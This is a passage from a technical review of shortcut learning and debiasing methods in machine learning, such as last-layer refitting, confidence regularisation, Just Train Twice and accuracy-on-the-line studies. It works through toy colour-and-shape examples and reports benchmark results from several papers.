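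A more specific explanation is that the debiasing loss can reverse a biased feature's link to the label instead of removing it. In the colour-and-shape example, debiased focal loss with γ = 1 cancels colour's link to the label, so representing colour does not help reduce the loss. A larger γ overcorrects, and the odds that colour indicates the correct label fall to 1 to 9 at γ = 2 and 1 to 81 at γ = 3. Colour then predicts the reweighted labels in reverse, which favours keeping it in the representation. Product of experts has the same effect when the bias-only model is overconfident.

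This would explain why extractability rises with γ. It would also mean that some debiased models still use the shortcut, but in the opposite direction. The HANS figures cannot rule this out because they cover only non-entailed pairs. A model that answered "not entailed" whenever all the words overlapped would score 100% on them.

Debiasing may also make a shortcut more extractable for a harmless reason. A model that learns to check word order when two sentences share all their words may first have to detect the overlap. Mendelson and Belinkov accept that a more extractable shortcut is not necessarily a bad sign, since information about negation, for instance, may help a model generalise.

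A linear probe cannot distinguish between these explanations because it does not show whether the last layer uses the information the probe detects. To find out, researchers would have to change that information in the representation and see whether the predictions change. A linear probe can also miss information. The representation with one number for colour and one for shape fully determines whether the two conflict, but a linear classifier can get at most three of the four combinations right.

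Higher compression means that debiasing made information about the shortcut easier for a linear classifier to read, not that it added any. The two sentences already determine whether their words overlap, and a representation computed from them cannot contain more information than they do. The easier access matters mainly if someone reuses the representation, because a new last layer trained on data with the same shortcut could easily learn to use it again, even if the original debiased model had stopped doing so.

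### Core features after standard training

If a robust model can still represent a shortcut, a model that relies on a shortcut might also represent the core features. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds by training a network on images where the background always matched the type of bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the same network scored 94%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained on grey backgrounds. It had learned to recognise the birds, but on ordinary images the background often had more influence on its predictions.

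Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, asked whether methods that use group labels learn better features. They took networks trained in different ways and refitted each network's last layer on held-out data with balanced groups, so that any remaining difference in accuracy would come from the representation. The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds.

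| Training method | Original last layer | Refitted last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 68.8% | 91.1% |
| Group DRO with early stopping | 90.6% | 90.0% |

Refitting the last layer removed group DRO's advantage over standard training. Across four image datasets and two text datasets, no method with group or class weighting then beat standard training by more than 1 to 2 points. Refitting did not improve the best group DRO models, except on satellite photographs, where the held-out images were more recent than the training images. Group DRO had apparently learned a good last layer but no better features than standard training.

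The effect of regularisation strength fits the same account. On CelebA, networks trained without an L2 penalty had the lowest worst-group accuracy, about 5 points below the best setting, but the highest after the last layer was refitted. The strong penalties that group DRO needs therefore seem to improve the last layer more than the features.

However, Waterbirds is a weak test of what training teaches a network. Izmailov and colleagues took a network pretrained on ImageNet and fitted only a last layer to the balanced data, without training the rest of the network on Waterbirds. It scored 88.2%, compared with 92.9% for a network also trained on Waterbirds. With a larger network and more pretraining data, the scores were 94.0% and 94.3%. On the other image datasets, training on the task improved the features of every network they tried.

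They also measured how well a linear classifier could detect the shortcut in the networks' representations before and after standard training. Gender became harder to detect in many of the CelebA networks, while Waterbirds and the satellite photographs showed no consistent trend. Fine-tuning BERT, by contrast, made word overlap much easier to detect, so the effect of standard training on a shortcut varies between tasks.

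### When standard training misses the core feature

Standard training does not always learn the core feature. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks from scratch on images made of two halves. The top half showed a handwritten 0 or 1 (the shortcut), and the bottom half showed a harder picture (the core feature). When the digit matched the label in every training image, the networks scored 0% on the worst group. Refitting the last layer could still recover the core feature well if the bottom half was another digit or an item of clothing, but not if it was a photograph of a car or lorry. When the digit matched the label in only 99% of the training images, refitting could recover the core feature from the photographs too.

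*How Robust Is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?* (Shi, Torr and colleagues, 2022) compares training methods on a similar task, where a handwritten digit always matched a photograph of a car or an aeroplane. Besides supervised training, it tests autoencoders, which learn to reconstruct their input, and self-supervised methods, which learn to give two altered versions of an image similar representations. Neither uses labels to train the representation. The table gives accuracy at recognising the photograph when the digits no longer match, averaged over the methods of each kind.

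| Training of the representation | Last layer fitted to training data | Last layer fitted to shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 50.7% | 51.5% |
| Autoencoders | 50.6% | 79.9% |
| Self-supervised | 51.3% | 86.1% |

All three networks do no better than guessing in the first column, so an ordinary test would not distinguish them. The second column shows that they fail for different reasons: the supervised network never learned to recognise the photographs, while the other two did and relied on the digit only in their last layers. However, Shi and colleagues used labelled data from the shifted distribution to fix those last layers. Their experiment is also an extreme case, because the shortcut correlates perfectly with the label.

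### Invariance on new environments

Aligning the training environments, as DANN and CORAL do, is useful only if the last layer then works in new environments too. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2022) examines where this fails by dividing the error on a new environment into four parts. The first part is the error on the training environments. The other three come from measuring the error on the new environment with a last layer fitted first to the new environment alone, then to both kinds of environment together, and then to the training environments alone. Each of these three parts is the increase over the previous error.

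The table applies this to the two-number representation of colour and shape, with a target where c = 0.1.

| Measurement | Error | Increase | Meaning of a large increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training error | 10% | 10 points | The model does not fit the training data |
| Target error, last layer fitted to the target | 10% | 0 points | The features do not work on the target |
| Target error, last layer fitted to both | 25% | 15 points | No single last layer suits both |
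| Target error, last layer fitted to training data | 90% | 65 points | Training chose the wrong last layer |

Galstyan and colleagues first used a version of Coloured MNIST in which each of five environments assigns its own random colours to three digits. All seven methods, including standard training, learned representations that did not reveal which training environment an image came from. But a linear classifier could still recognise images from a new environment, and the methods' error in classifying digits there was usually above 80%. The representations still separated the digits in the new environment, so the error came either from the last layer or from the absence of a last layer that would work in every environment. Only one method, which penalises statistical dependence between representation and environment, also achieved invariance on new environments. With the right penalty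 strength, its error there was 9%, the same as its training error, but a stronger penalty made the representation collapse.

The failure on Camelyon17 was different. After the first few passes through the data, the hospitals, including the new ones, became harder to tell apart, while the features became less reliable for finding tumours in the new hospitals. For the better models, this loss of reliability was the largest part of the error. It happened even in standard training, which has no invariance penalty. Galstyan and colleagues say they do not know whether invariance caused the damage.

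They then took a network pretrained on ImageNet without labels, froze its representation and trained only the last layer. A linear classifier could easily use this representation to tell the hospitals apart, but the network's error on the test hospital was 7% to 8%, compared with 28.7% for a network trained from random weights. Invariance is therefore not necessary for good results on a new hospital. The experiment doesn't show how much avoiding invariance helps, because the two networks also differed in architecture and pretraining.

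### Features that training discards

In *Learning useful representations for shifting tasks and distributions*, Zhang and Bottou (2022) argue that training on one distribution tends to produce representations with too few features for later shifts. They define a set of features as containing new information if adding it to an existing representation lowers the loss of the best linear classifier, so whether a feature is informative depends on the data. For example, if each image shows a digit beside a photograph and the digit always matches the label, a feature that recognises the photograph adds no information. Training therefore does nothing to preserve that feature, even though it is the only useful one on a target distribution where the digits are random.

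To test the argument, they trained ten copies of a network on ImageNet with different random seeds, joined their representations into one vector, and fitted a new last layer to it. Accuracy rose from 75.6% for a single network to 78.4% on ImageNet, and from 37.9% to 49.7% on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs. The copies had learned different features, and combining them helped far more on the new task.

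Size alone does not explain the gain. A single wide network with more parameters than the ten copies together scored 78.5% on ImageNet but only 38.7% on iNaturalist. Four copies trained jointly as one network reached 41.9% on iNaturalist, while four trained separately reached 46.6%. Five combined snapshots from a single training run did about as well as five separate networks at learning new classes from a few examples, which suggests that a network learns useful features during training and later loses them.

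An L2 penalty can make this worse. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a slight penalty raised accuracy from 91.4% to 94.9%. But when Zhang and Bottou fitted a new last layer for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, the network trained with the penalty scored 29.2%, compared with 49.7% for the network trained without it. A developer who chose the penalty by in-distribution accuracy would have picked the worse representation for the new task.

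These comparisons use labelled data from the new task to fit the last layer. Camelyon17 is a stricter test because the method gets no labels from the test hospital. With all settings chosen on the training hospitals, standard training scored 66.6% on the test hospital, with a standard deviation of 9.8 points between runs. Joining the representations of 20 networks raised accuracy to 76.5% and reduced the standard deviation to 0.5 points. With joined representations, using VREx, an invariance method, instead of standard training made almost no difference (76.4%). More features therefore helped without any target knowledge, although accuracy remained well below the 93.2% that Koh and colleagues measured on the training hospitals.

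### Vision-language models in 2025 and 2026

Recent methods for debiasing models that represent images and text together often edit the finished representation. One such method, *SFID*, replaces the coordinates that carry the most information about an attribute such as gender. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025) reports that linear probes for race, gender and age lost less than 1% of their accuracy after this edit. Even replacing 100 of the 512 coordinates had little effect, because the information is spread over many coordinates and can still be recovered from those left unchanged.

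Where a method edits the model also matters. *Debiasing CLIP* (2025) locates which of the network's attention heads carry the shortcut and which carry the feature needed for the task. Removing the shortcut's direction from those heads alone worked better than existing methods that remove it from the whole representation. The experiments cover only CLIP models.

Editing can also damage the core features. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026) tested three debiasing methods that rely on a language model to name the biases. On UrbanCars, where backgrounds and nearby objects serve as shortcuts, an ordinary linear classifier on the unedited representation had a worst-group accuracy of 38.7%. After debiasing, the same kind of classifier had a worst-group accuracy between 3.2% and 11.3%, and average accuracy also fell.

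These studies edit a pretrained model, while Mendelson and Belinkov examined models debiased during training, so the newer studies do not directly test whether the 2021 finding holds for newer models. They do show that researchers still have to measure whether a shortcut is present separately from how accurate the predictions are. Researchers would need a probe to tell whether the failed edits on UrbanCars left the shortcuts in place, removed the core features or did both.

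## The loss of in-distribution accuracy

The failed edits on UrbanCars lowered average accuracy as well as worst-group accuracy, so a developer would gain nothing from them. More often, a debiasing method raises accuracy on the target and lowers it on the training distribution. Part of that loss is unavoidable if the model is to ignore the shortcut. The rest comes from how the method corrects the model, and a better method can avoid it.

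### Why accuracy falls

A model that stops using a shortcut loses the accuracy the shortcut added on the training distribution. In the colour-and-shape example, switching from the colour rule to the shape rule lowers in-distribution accuracy from 90% to 75%. No training procedure can recover these 15 points, because no rule that ignores colour exceeds 75%. A developer can avoid the loss only by knowing where each input comes from. If every slide is labelled with its hospital, for instance, the developer can keep the colour rule for the old hospitals and use the shape rule for the new ones.

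Debiasing can also leave the model with less data to learn from, because many methods discard or down-weight the examples on which the shortcut works. Suppose colour predicts the label correctly in 90% of examples. Debiased focal loss with γ = 1 and a calibrated bias-only model gives those examples a weight of 0.1 and the rest a weight of 0.9. The effective sample size of 10,000 examples is then 3,600, and the model may learn to recognise shapes less well.

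*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) reports an experiment on a version of Coloured MNIST in which a model was given only grey images, so it could not use colour. Its accuracy on the shifted test data was 82.0% with 500 training examples and 93.0% with 2,000. A method that cut the effective sample from 2,000 to 500 could therefore lose about 11 points of accuracy on this task, even if it completely prevented the model from relying on colour. More training data reduces this loss, as does using a method that keeps learning from every example.

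Overcorrection is the remaining cause. A model trained against an overconfident bias-only model can learn the reversed colour rule, which scores 10% on the training distribution. Of the 80 points it loses, 15 come from ignoring colour, and calibrating the bias-only model would prevent the loss of the other 65. Developers who know the shortcut can check for overcorrection in held-out training data. The shape rule is equally accurate whether or not colour predicts the correct label, while an overcorrected model does better on the examples where colour predicts the wrong one. With real data the comparison is less conclusive, since one set of examples may be harder.

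### How common the target has to be

Suppose a fraction q of the inputs that a deployed model receives comes from the target with c = 0.1, and the rest comes from the training distribution. Switching from colour to shape loses 15 points on the ordinary inputs and gains 65 on the shifted ones. The switch pays when

65q > 15(1 − q), or q > 15/80 = 18.75%.

In general, a method that loses L points in distribution and gains G on the target pays when q exceeds L/(L + G). The break-even point rises quickly as the target becomes milder:

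| Target | Gain from switching to shape | Break-even share of target inputs |
|---|---|---|
| c = 0.1 | 65 points | 18.75% |
| c = 0.3 | 45 points | 25% |
| c = 0.5 | 25 points | 37.5% |
| c = 0.7 | 5 points | 75% |

If a fraction q of the inputs are shifted, the mixture of ordinary and shifted inputs is itself a distribution, in which colour is right with frequency 0.9 − 0.8q. At q = 18.75% this frequency is 0.75, which is also the accuracy of shape, so shape is more accurate than colour when q is higher. Above 81.25% the frequency falls below 0.25, and the reversed colour rule is more accurate than either shape or the original colour rule.

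The calculation treats all errors as equally bad. If an error on a shifted input does twice as much harm as one on an ordinary input, the break-even share drops to 15/(15 + 130), or about 10%. A hospital whose rare cases are also its most dangerous may therefore want a robust model.

Giving up a stronger shortcut loses more accuracy in distribution and gains more when the shortcut fails. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulated a similar problem in which colour agreed with the label 98% of the time in training and 2% of the time in the test. Standard training scored close to 99% in training and 14% in the test, while a model that used only shape scored about 85% on both. The break-even share is about 16%, slightly lower than in the example with c = 0.1, although the shape-only model loses nearly the same number of points in distribution.

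### Product of experts and confidence regularisation

In 2020, Utama and colleagues tried to remove the loss that came with product of experts and the learned-mixin. They trained BERT on three tasks and tested each model both on ordinary data and on a test set where the shortcut fails. These test sets were HANS for MNLI and FEVER-Symmetric for FEVER. The third task, Quora Question Pairs (QQP), is to decide whether two questions are duplicates. Its shortcut test set, PAWS, consists of pairs that share most of their words but are mostly not duplicates.

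Their own method, confidence regularisation, keeps every training example but makes the model less certain about those that the shortcut can solve. It works as follows:

1. Train a teacher, an ordinary BERT, on the task.
2. Train a bias-only model, and record the probability βᵢ that it gives to the correct label of each training example i. This is the example's bias weight.
3. Soften the teacher's probabilities p̂ᵢ for that example according to the bias weight.
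4. Train a new BERT to reproduce the softened probabilities instead of the original labels.

The softening formula for label j is

S(p̂ᵢ, βᵢ)ⱼ = p̂ᵢⱼ^(1−βᵢ) / Σₖ p̂ᵢₖ^(1−βᵢ).

Suppose the teacher gives three labels probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, and the bias weight is 0.8. Raising each probability to the power 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 gives 0.979, 0.603 and 0.457. Dividing by their sum gives targets of about 0.48, 0.30 and 0.22. A bias weight of 0 would leave the teacher's output unchanged, and a weight of 1 would give each label a probability of one third.

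The table compares the two methods with standard training. The MNLI figures for each method come from the one run with the median score on the special test, and the other figures are averages over five runs.

| Test | Standard training | Product of experts | Confidence regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 84.6% | 83.0% | 84.7% |
| HANS | 61.1% | 69.2% | 69.1% |
| FEVER | 85.8% | 83.3% | 86.4% |
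| FEVER-Symmetric | 57.9% | 61.7% | 60.5% |
| QQP, duplicates | 88.4% | 80.8% | 85.0% |
| QQP, non-duplicates | 92.5% | 93.5% | 91.5% |
| PAWS, duplicates | 96.9% | 71.0% | 91.0% |
| PAWS, non-duplicates | 9.8% | 49.9% | 19.8% |

Product of experts and confidence regularisation both gained about 8 points on HANS. Product of experts lost 1.6 points on MNLI, so by the formula above it raises overall accuracy only if more than about a sixth of all inputs resemble HANS. Confidence regularisation lost nothing on MNLI, so it is the better choice on this pair of tests however rare such inputs are.

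The advantage was smaller for the other MNLI shortcut, the wording of the hypothesis. On the hard set, product of experts raised accuracy from 76.8% to 79.8%, while confidence regularisation raised it only to 78.3%. The learned-mixin reached 79.2%, but its accuracy on ordinary MNLI data fell by about 5 points.

On PAWS, much of the apparent gain came from calling fewer pairs duplicates. The model with standard training labelled as duplicates 96.9% of the true duplicates and 90.2% of the non-duplicates. With product of experts, these rates fell to 71.0% and 50.1%. The gap between them tripled, from about 7 points to 21, but the model also missed far more of the true duplicates. If both classes count equally, product of experts gained 7.1 points on PAWS and lost 3.3 on QQP, so it raises average accuracy when more than about 32% of inputs resemble PAWS. Confidence regularisation, which was designed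 to reduce the in-distribution loss, gained 2.1 points and lost 2.2, so it raises average accuracy only when that share exceeds about 52%.

### How confidence regularisation avoids the loss

Part of the improvement on HANS required no knowledge of the shortcut. When Utama and colleagues trained the new model on the teacher's unsoftened output, its HANS accuracy rose from 61.1% to 64.4%. Weighting examples by the softened probability of the correct label, without imitating the teacher, raised it to 65.3%. Only the full method, which combines imitation with softening, reached 69.1%.

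The formula also explains why in-distribution accuracy is maintained. Softening reduces the teacher's confidence but never changes how it ranks the labels. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the new model would therefore choose the same label as the teacher on every input. In the colour-and-shape example, the teacher gives colour's label a probability of 75% when the features conflict. Confidence regularisation with a calibrated bias-only model lowers this to about 58%, so the new model still predicts colour's label and scores 10% at c = 0.1.

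Confidence regularisation thus avoids the loss of accuracy that comes from giving up a predictive feature, because in the limit it keeps the feature. Its gains must come from inputs whose labels are left in some doubt by the training data. This fits HANS, since MNLI has very few pairs in which the words overlap completely but the premise does not entail the hypothesis.

It also fits the weak results on QQP, where word-overlap features alone solve almost 80% of the training examples. The bias-only model gives the correct label a probability above 0.8 in 53% of QQP training examples, compared with 12% in MNLI. With two labels, a teacher's probability of 0.95 and a bias weight of 0.9 produce a target of 0.57, which barely indicates which label is right. When most targets are this close to even, the model has too little to learn from, and accuracy suffers on in-distribution data too.

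Labelled examples that contradict the shortcut help with this problem. When Utama and colleagues added 2,500 PAWS examples to the training data, overall accuracy on PAWS was 77.05% with confidence regularisation and 71.63% with standard training. Confidence regularisation worked best with labelled data from the target distribution.

Product of experts loses accuracy for a different reason. Most of its loss on MNLI came from examples that the bias-only model already solved, since these hardly affect the main model during training. Multiplying the bias-only model's predictions back in at test time restored the accuracy on MNLI but brought back the poor results on HANS. The experiment doesn't show whether the main model lost accuracy because it no longer used the shortcut or because it effectively had less training data, since the bias-only model can make up for either.

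### Do the two accuracies rise together?

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found that, on most of the datasets they examined, models that were more accurate on ordinary data also tended to be more robust. They trained more than 3,000 models, ranging from nearest-neighbour classifiers to modern networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on the training distribution against its accuracy on a shifted one. Their results suggest that robustness does not always reduce in-distribution accuracy.

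"Accuracy on the Line" plotted models' out-of-distribution accuracy against their in-distribution accuracy on a probit scale, which replaces an accuracy a with Φ⁻¹(a), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. On each dataset the models lay close to a straight line. The share of variation that the line explained (R²) was 0.997 for 1,060 models on a newly collected version of CIFAR-10, 0.996 for 219 models on a new version of ImageNet and 0.984 for 162 models on satellite photographs. Longer training, different settings or more data moved a model along the line but not off it.

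Accuracy can drop sharply on the target even when it is linearly related to in-distribution accuracy on the probit scale. If the target score were always one unit lower on that scale, a model with 97.7% accuracy in distribution would score 84% on the target, and one with 84% would score 50%. But a developer could still improve target accuracy just by improving in-distribution accuracy.

Camelyon17 was an exception to the linear relation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. Among models with 95% accuracy on the training hospitals, accuracy on the new hospital ranged from about 50% to 95%. The relation was also weak for some artificial image corruptions, such as added noise. Miller and colleagues left open whether methods designed for robustness could achieve higher out-of-distribution accuracy than the linear relation predicts.

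The colour-and-shape example can produce either pattern, depending on which models one compares. If all the models ignore colour and differ only in how well they recognise shapes, the two accuracies rise together. Suppose instead that they recognise shapes perfectly but differ in how often they follow colour when it conflicts with shape. A model that follows colour in a fraction r of these conflicts scores 75 + 15r percent in distribution and 75 − 65r percent at c = 0.1. Target accuracy then falls by 4.3 points for each point gained in distribution.

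In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) looked for this second pattern in real data. They took ten networks that the Camelyon17 team had trained with different random seeds, froze everything except the last layer, and retrained that layer for between one and ten passes through the data. Within most of the ten networks, more training slightly raised accuracy on the training hospitals and lowered it on the new one.

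They also trained groups of 24 last layers with a penalty for relying on the same features, to cover a wider range of models. With these models included, the inverse relation was obvious, although both accuracies still rose together in part of the range. The inverse relation disappeared when they pooled all ten networks and kept only the ordinary models trained for ten passes. These models had nearly the same in-distribution accuracy but very different accuracy on data from the new hospital.

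Earlier studies could therefore have missed the trade-off by comparing only models that had finished training or had been chosen for their in-distribution accuracy. Teney and colleagues found the trade-off to varying degrees on four of five other datasets, including Waterbirds and a collection of research papers from different years.

They also prove that the loss of in-distribution accuracy can occur in linear regression. Suppose a core feature predicts y with a squared error of 1, and a shortcut equals y plus independent noise. If the noise variance is 0.25 in training, the best predictor gives the shortcut a weight of 0.8 and the core feature a weight of 0.2, and its squared error is 0.2. On a target where the noise variance is 4, the error of the same predictor rises to 0.04 + 0.64 × 4 = 2.6. A predictor that uses only the core feature has an error of 1 on both distributions.

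Teney and colleagues do not claim to know how common the trade-off is, but they expect it to depend on the size of the shift. In their view, both accuracies rise together when the shift is mild, but can stop rising together or move in opposite directions as more features become misleading. Methods that add knowledge about the task had already exceeded the highest accuracy of their Camelyon17 models, both in-distribution and on the new hospital, so the trade-off among those models is not a limit for the task.

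### The choice of benchmark and the use of averages

Later critics argue that common benchmarks are bad at revealing harmful shortcuts. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* derives conditions under which a shift exposes a model's reliance on a shortcut, and shows that the usual positive relation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy disappears under those conditions. It audits leading datasets and finds that most still show the positive relation, which suggests that they do not test for reliance on shortcuts as intended. It recommends looking for natural changes, such as a pandemic, that break a correlation in the training data.

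This weakens the case for judging debiasing methods on those datasets, but the datasets may still represent the shifts that many developers face. If shortcuts seldom reverse in practice, a method that lowers in-distribution accuracy to prepare for a reversal will seldom be worth using.

*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a positive relation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy over a whole test set can hide a negative one within parts of it. The paper's method, OODSelect, searches the shifted data for subsets on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy do worse. OODSelect found such subsets in widely used benchmarks, and some contained more than half of the test data.

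In the colour-and-shape example, suppose 90% of a test set comes from the training distribution and 10% from the target with c = 0.1. Switching from the shape rule to the colour rule raises overall accuracy from 75% to 82%, but lowers accuracy on the target examples from 75% to 10%. Someone who saw only the overall accuracy would conclude that the colour rule was more robust.

The same problem appears in chest X-rays. According to MIT's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, some of the best models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at another, although their average accuracy there was high. Searching many subsets can turn up unfavourable ones by chance, but Salaudeen and colleagues report that the subsets they found are semantically coherent, which makes chance a less likely explanation. A developer who has only the average accuracy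 on the target distribution cannot tell which patients are at risk.

### Combining a standard model with a robust one

Instead of choosing between a standard model and a debiased one, a developer can combine them. Weight interpolation averages their parameters:

θ_α = (1 − α) θ_standard + α θ_robust,

where α runs from 0 to 1. The result is a single network that costs no more to run than either original. The two networks need the same architecture, and usually the same pretrained starting point. Otherwise the same unit may do different jobs in the two networks, and the average may do neither.

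Interpolation cannot remove the loss of accuracy from giving up a predictive feature. In the two-number representation of colour and shape, the standard last layer has weights of 2.2 for colour and 1.1 for shape, and the robust one has 0 and 1.1. The interpolated weight on colour is 2.2(1 − α), which is larger than the weight on shape when α is below 0.5. The model then scores 90% in distribution and 10% at c = 0.1. When α is above 0.5, it scores 75% on both. The change would be more gradual with real images, which vary in how clearly they show each feature, but adjusting α would still only give a compromise between the two accuracies. Interpolation can do better than a compromise when the two models make different mistakes for other reasons, such as a small effective sample, because averaging cancels some of those mistakes.

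Someone also has to choose α, and as with λ in IRM, held-out training data would favour a value that keeps the colour rule.

A calibrated ensemble keeps both the standard model and the robust model. The developer calibrates each one on held-out training data, for example with temperature scaling, and then averages their probabilities. When the models disagree, the ensemble makes the same prediction as the more confident one. Suppose the possible labels are A and B, and on a familiar input the standard model gives A a probability of 0.95 and the robust model gives it 0.30. The average is 0.625, so the ensemble predicts A, as the standard model does. On a slide from an unfamiliar scanner, the two probabilities might be 0.55 and 0.10. The average is then 0.325, so the ensemble predicts B, as the robust model does.

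Averaging avoids the loss if the standard model becomes less confident on inputs that it gets wrong. Calibration on the training distribution does not guarantee that. If the standard model gave A a probability of 0.98 on the unfamiliar slide, the combined prediction would be A, because the average probability of A would be 0.54.

Reversed shortcuts are harder for an ensemble than unfamiliar inputs. When colour and shape conflict, the calibrated standard model assigns 75% probability to the label indicated by colour and the shape model assigns it 25%, so their average is a tie. This happens on both the training and target distributions, because each input looks the same in both. The input therefore provides no evidence about which model to trust.

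A developer can also correct a model only partly. In *Debiasing classifiers*, Agrawal, Bischl and colleagues (2020) studied methods that make a classifier's decisions fairer between groups of people, such as men and women. They found that full correction made results vary more between samples, and that partial correction could give fairer decisions on new data. They did not test a distribution shift, but debiasing with few effective examples carries a similar risk.

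### Later measurements of the cost

Training on shifted data can lower accuracy on ordinary data if the shift is too strong. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) added darkened and noisy photographs to a clean CIFAR-10 training set. Models trained with moderate damage also handled milder damage well, but those trained with the strongest damage did worse on mildly damaged photographs and even on clean ones. This did not happen with noisy handwritten digits, where models trained on the strongest noise also coped with weaker noise. A developer who knows what kind of damage to expect may therefore also need to know how severe it will be.

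Models that answer questions about images show a similar loss. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned two of them, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct and Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, on mixtures of ordinary examples and examples that involve shortcuts, all from the same benchmarks. As the share of shortcut examples rose from 0% to 100%, both models became more accurate on types of shortcut absent from the fine-tuning data and less accurate on ordinary examples.

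The improvement on new shortcuts is encouraging because the developers did not have to name those shortcuts in advance. In-distribution accuracy may have fallen because the original models answered some ordinary questions correctly by relying on shortcuts. The models may also have overcorrected, since a model may learn to avoid obvious answers in general if they are usually wrong in the fine-tuning data. The fine-tuning mixture affects both, so the experiment does not show how much of the loss a better mixture could avoid.

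Robustness can sometimes improve without any loss of in-distribution accuracy. In *Beyond What Seems Necessary*, Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained language models with a reward only for a correct final answer to a mathematical problem, and varied how much text the models could write while reasoning. Beyond some length, accuracy on the training topics stopped improving, but accuracy on other topics kept rising. The same happened when the researchers increased the number of repetitions in networks that apply one block of layers repeatedly.

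One of their theorems shows how repetition can help. Suppose a learner has to find the function that sends each of five points on a ring to the next one, and the training data cover only four of the points. If any function is allowed, the learner can fit those four and send the fifth anywhere. If the function has to be some function applied six times in a row, only the correct one fits the four points, so the learner gets the fifth right without any information about it.

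This works because the true function has the structure that repetition imposes. Longer reasoning also takes more computation, and a developer who looked only at accuracy on the training topics would have no reason to use it.

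## Inferring the shortcut from the training data

To name a shortcut or label groups, someone has to suspect in advance what will fail on the target. Several methods try to find the shortcut in the training data instead, mostly by looking at the mistakes of a weak or briefly trained model. They assume that a network learns the shortcut sooner, or with less capacity, than the core feature.

### Just Train Twice

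Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, proposed a simple version:

1. Train a network in the standard way, but stop after T passes through the data, before it has memorised the rare examples.
2. Collect the training examples that this network misclassifies.
3. Build a new training set with λ copies of each misclassified example and one copy of every other example.
4. Train the final network on the new set in the standard way.

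Suppose the colour-and-shape training set has 10,000 examples. The first network follows colour, so it misclassifies exactly the 1,000 examples where colour gives the wrong label. With λ = 9, colour gives the right label in half of the new training set, and the final network learns the shape rule. It learns the colour rule instead if λ is below 3, and the reversed colour rule if λ is above 27.

On Waterbirds, the first network misclassified 87.5% of the waterbirds on land. These images made up 19.1% of its errors but only 1.2% of the training set. Replacing each misclassified image with a random one from the same group hardly changed the final worst-group accuracy (86.7% to 86%), so the mix of groups matters more than the individual images. However, part of the gain is unrelated to the shortcut. Waterbirds are the rarer class, and the errors also included many waterbirds on water. When Liu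 and colleagues left out the waterbirds on water, worst-group accuracy fell to 80.7%.

Liu and colleagues chose T and λ by worst-group accuracy on validation images with group labels. The table compares this with choosing them by average validation accuracy, and includes two earlier methods that also train without group labels. Learning from Failure trains a deliberately biased network alongside the main one, and CVaR DRO minimises the loss on the fraction of examples that currently have the highest loss.

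| Method | Waterbirds, tuned with group labels | Waterbirds, tuned by average | CelebA, tuned with group labels | CelebA, tuned by average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 62.5% | 81.1% | 40.6% |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0% | 44.1% | 77.2% | 24.4% |
| CVaR DRO | 75.9% | 62.0% | 64.4% | 36.1% |

Standard training scored 72.6% on Waterbirds and 47.2% on CelebA. All three methods did worse than standard training when tuned without group labels. The comparison slightly favors standard training, because Liu and colleagues tuned it with group labels, but a developer without them can't count on any improvement.

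Selecting settings by average accuracy gives the wrong ones here, as it does with IRM, because it favours a model that keeps the shortcut. In the colour-and-shape example, it would lead to a λ below 3, which leaves the colour rule in place.

The method saves a lot of labelling. Tuning on a tenth of the Waterbirds validation set (119 images) still gave 86.9%, though tuning on a twentieth gave 76.0%. But as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, whoever labels those images must already know the shortcut. They tested the method on four datasets in which earlier researchers had identified a shortcut.

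### Weak models in place of a bias-only model

In language tasks, researchers have replaced the hand-built bias-only model of earlier methods with a weak model. *Learning from others' mistakes* (Sanh, Wolf and colleagues, 2020) fine-tuned TinyBERT on MNLI, froze it, and trained the much larger BERT against it with product of experts.

Sanh and colleagues sorted 1,000 training examples that TinyBERT got wrong with high confidence to see what it had learned. In 43% of them, TinyBERT had predicted a contradiction and the hypothesis contained a negation. In another 43%, it had predicted entailment and the premise and hypothesis shared many words. Other researchers had already found these two shortcuts by hand, but Sanh and colleagues were looking for them and could have missed others.

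| Model | MNLI | HANS, entailed pairs | HANS, non-entailed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyBERT alone | 66.9% | 99.8% | 0.4% |
| BERT, standard training | 84.5% | 98.1% | 26.7% |
| BERT, trained against TinyBERT | 81.4% | 81.1% | 56.4% |
| The same, with the ordinary loss added | 83.3% | 94.5% | 41.4% |
| BERT, trained against a 41-million-parameter model | 28% | 3% | 97% |

Training against TinyBERT raised accuracy over all HANS pairs from 62.4% to 68.8%, about what Clark and colleagues achieved with features designed to capture word overlap. On the hard MNLI set, which tests for shortcuts in the hypothesis, accuracy barely changed (from 77.0% to 76.5%).

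The weak model in the last row was too capable. It had learned much of the task as well as the shortcuts, so correcting for it pushed the main model away from correct answers. The main model's MNLI accuracy is below the 33% expected from guessing, yet it has the best score on the pairs designed to break the shortcut. A developer would notice a failure this large, but smaller differences are harder to judge. As the weak model grew, HANS accuracy at first rose while MNLI accuracy fell, so choosing the weak model's size by MNLI accuracy would favour the weakest correction.

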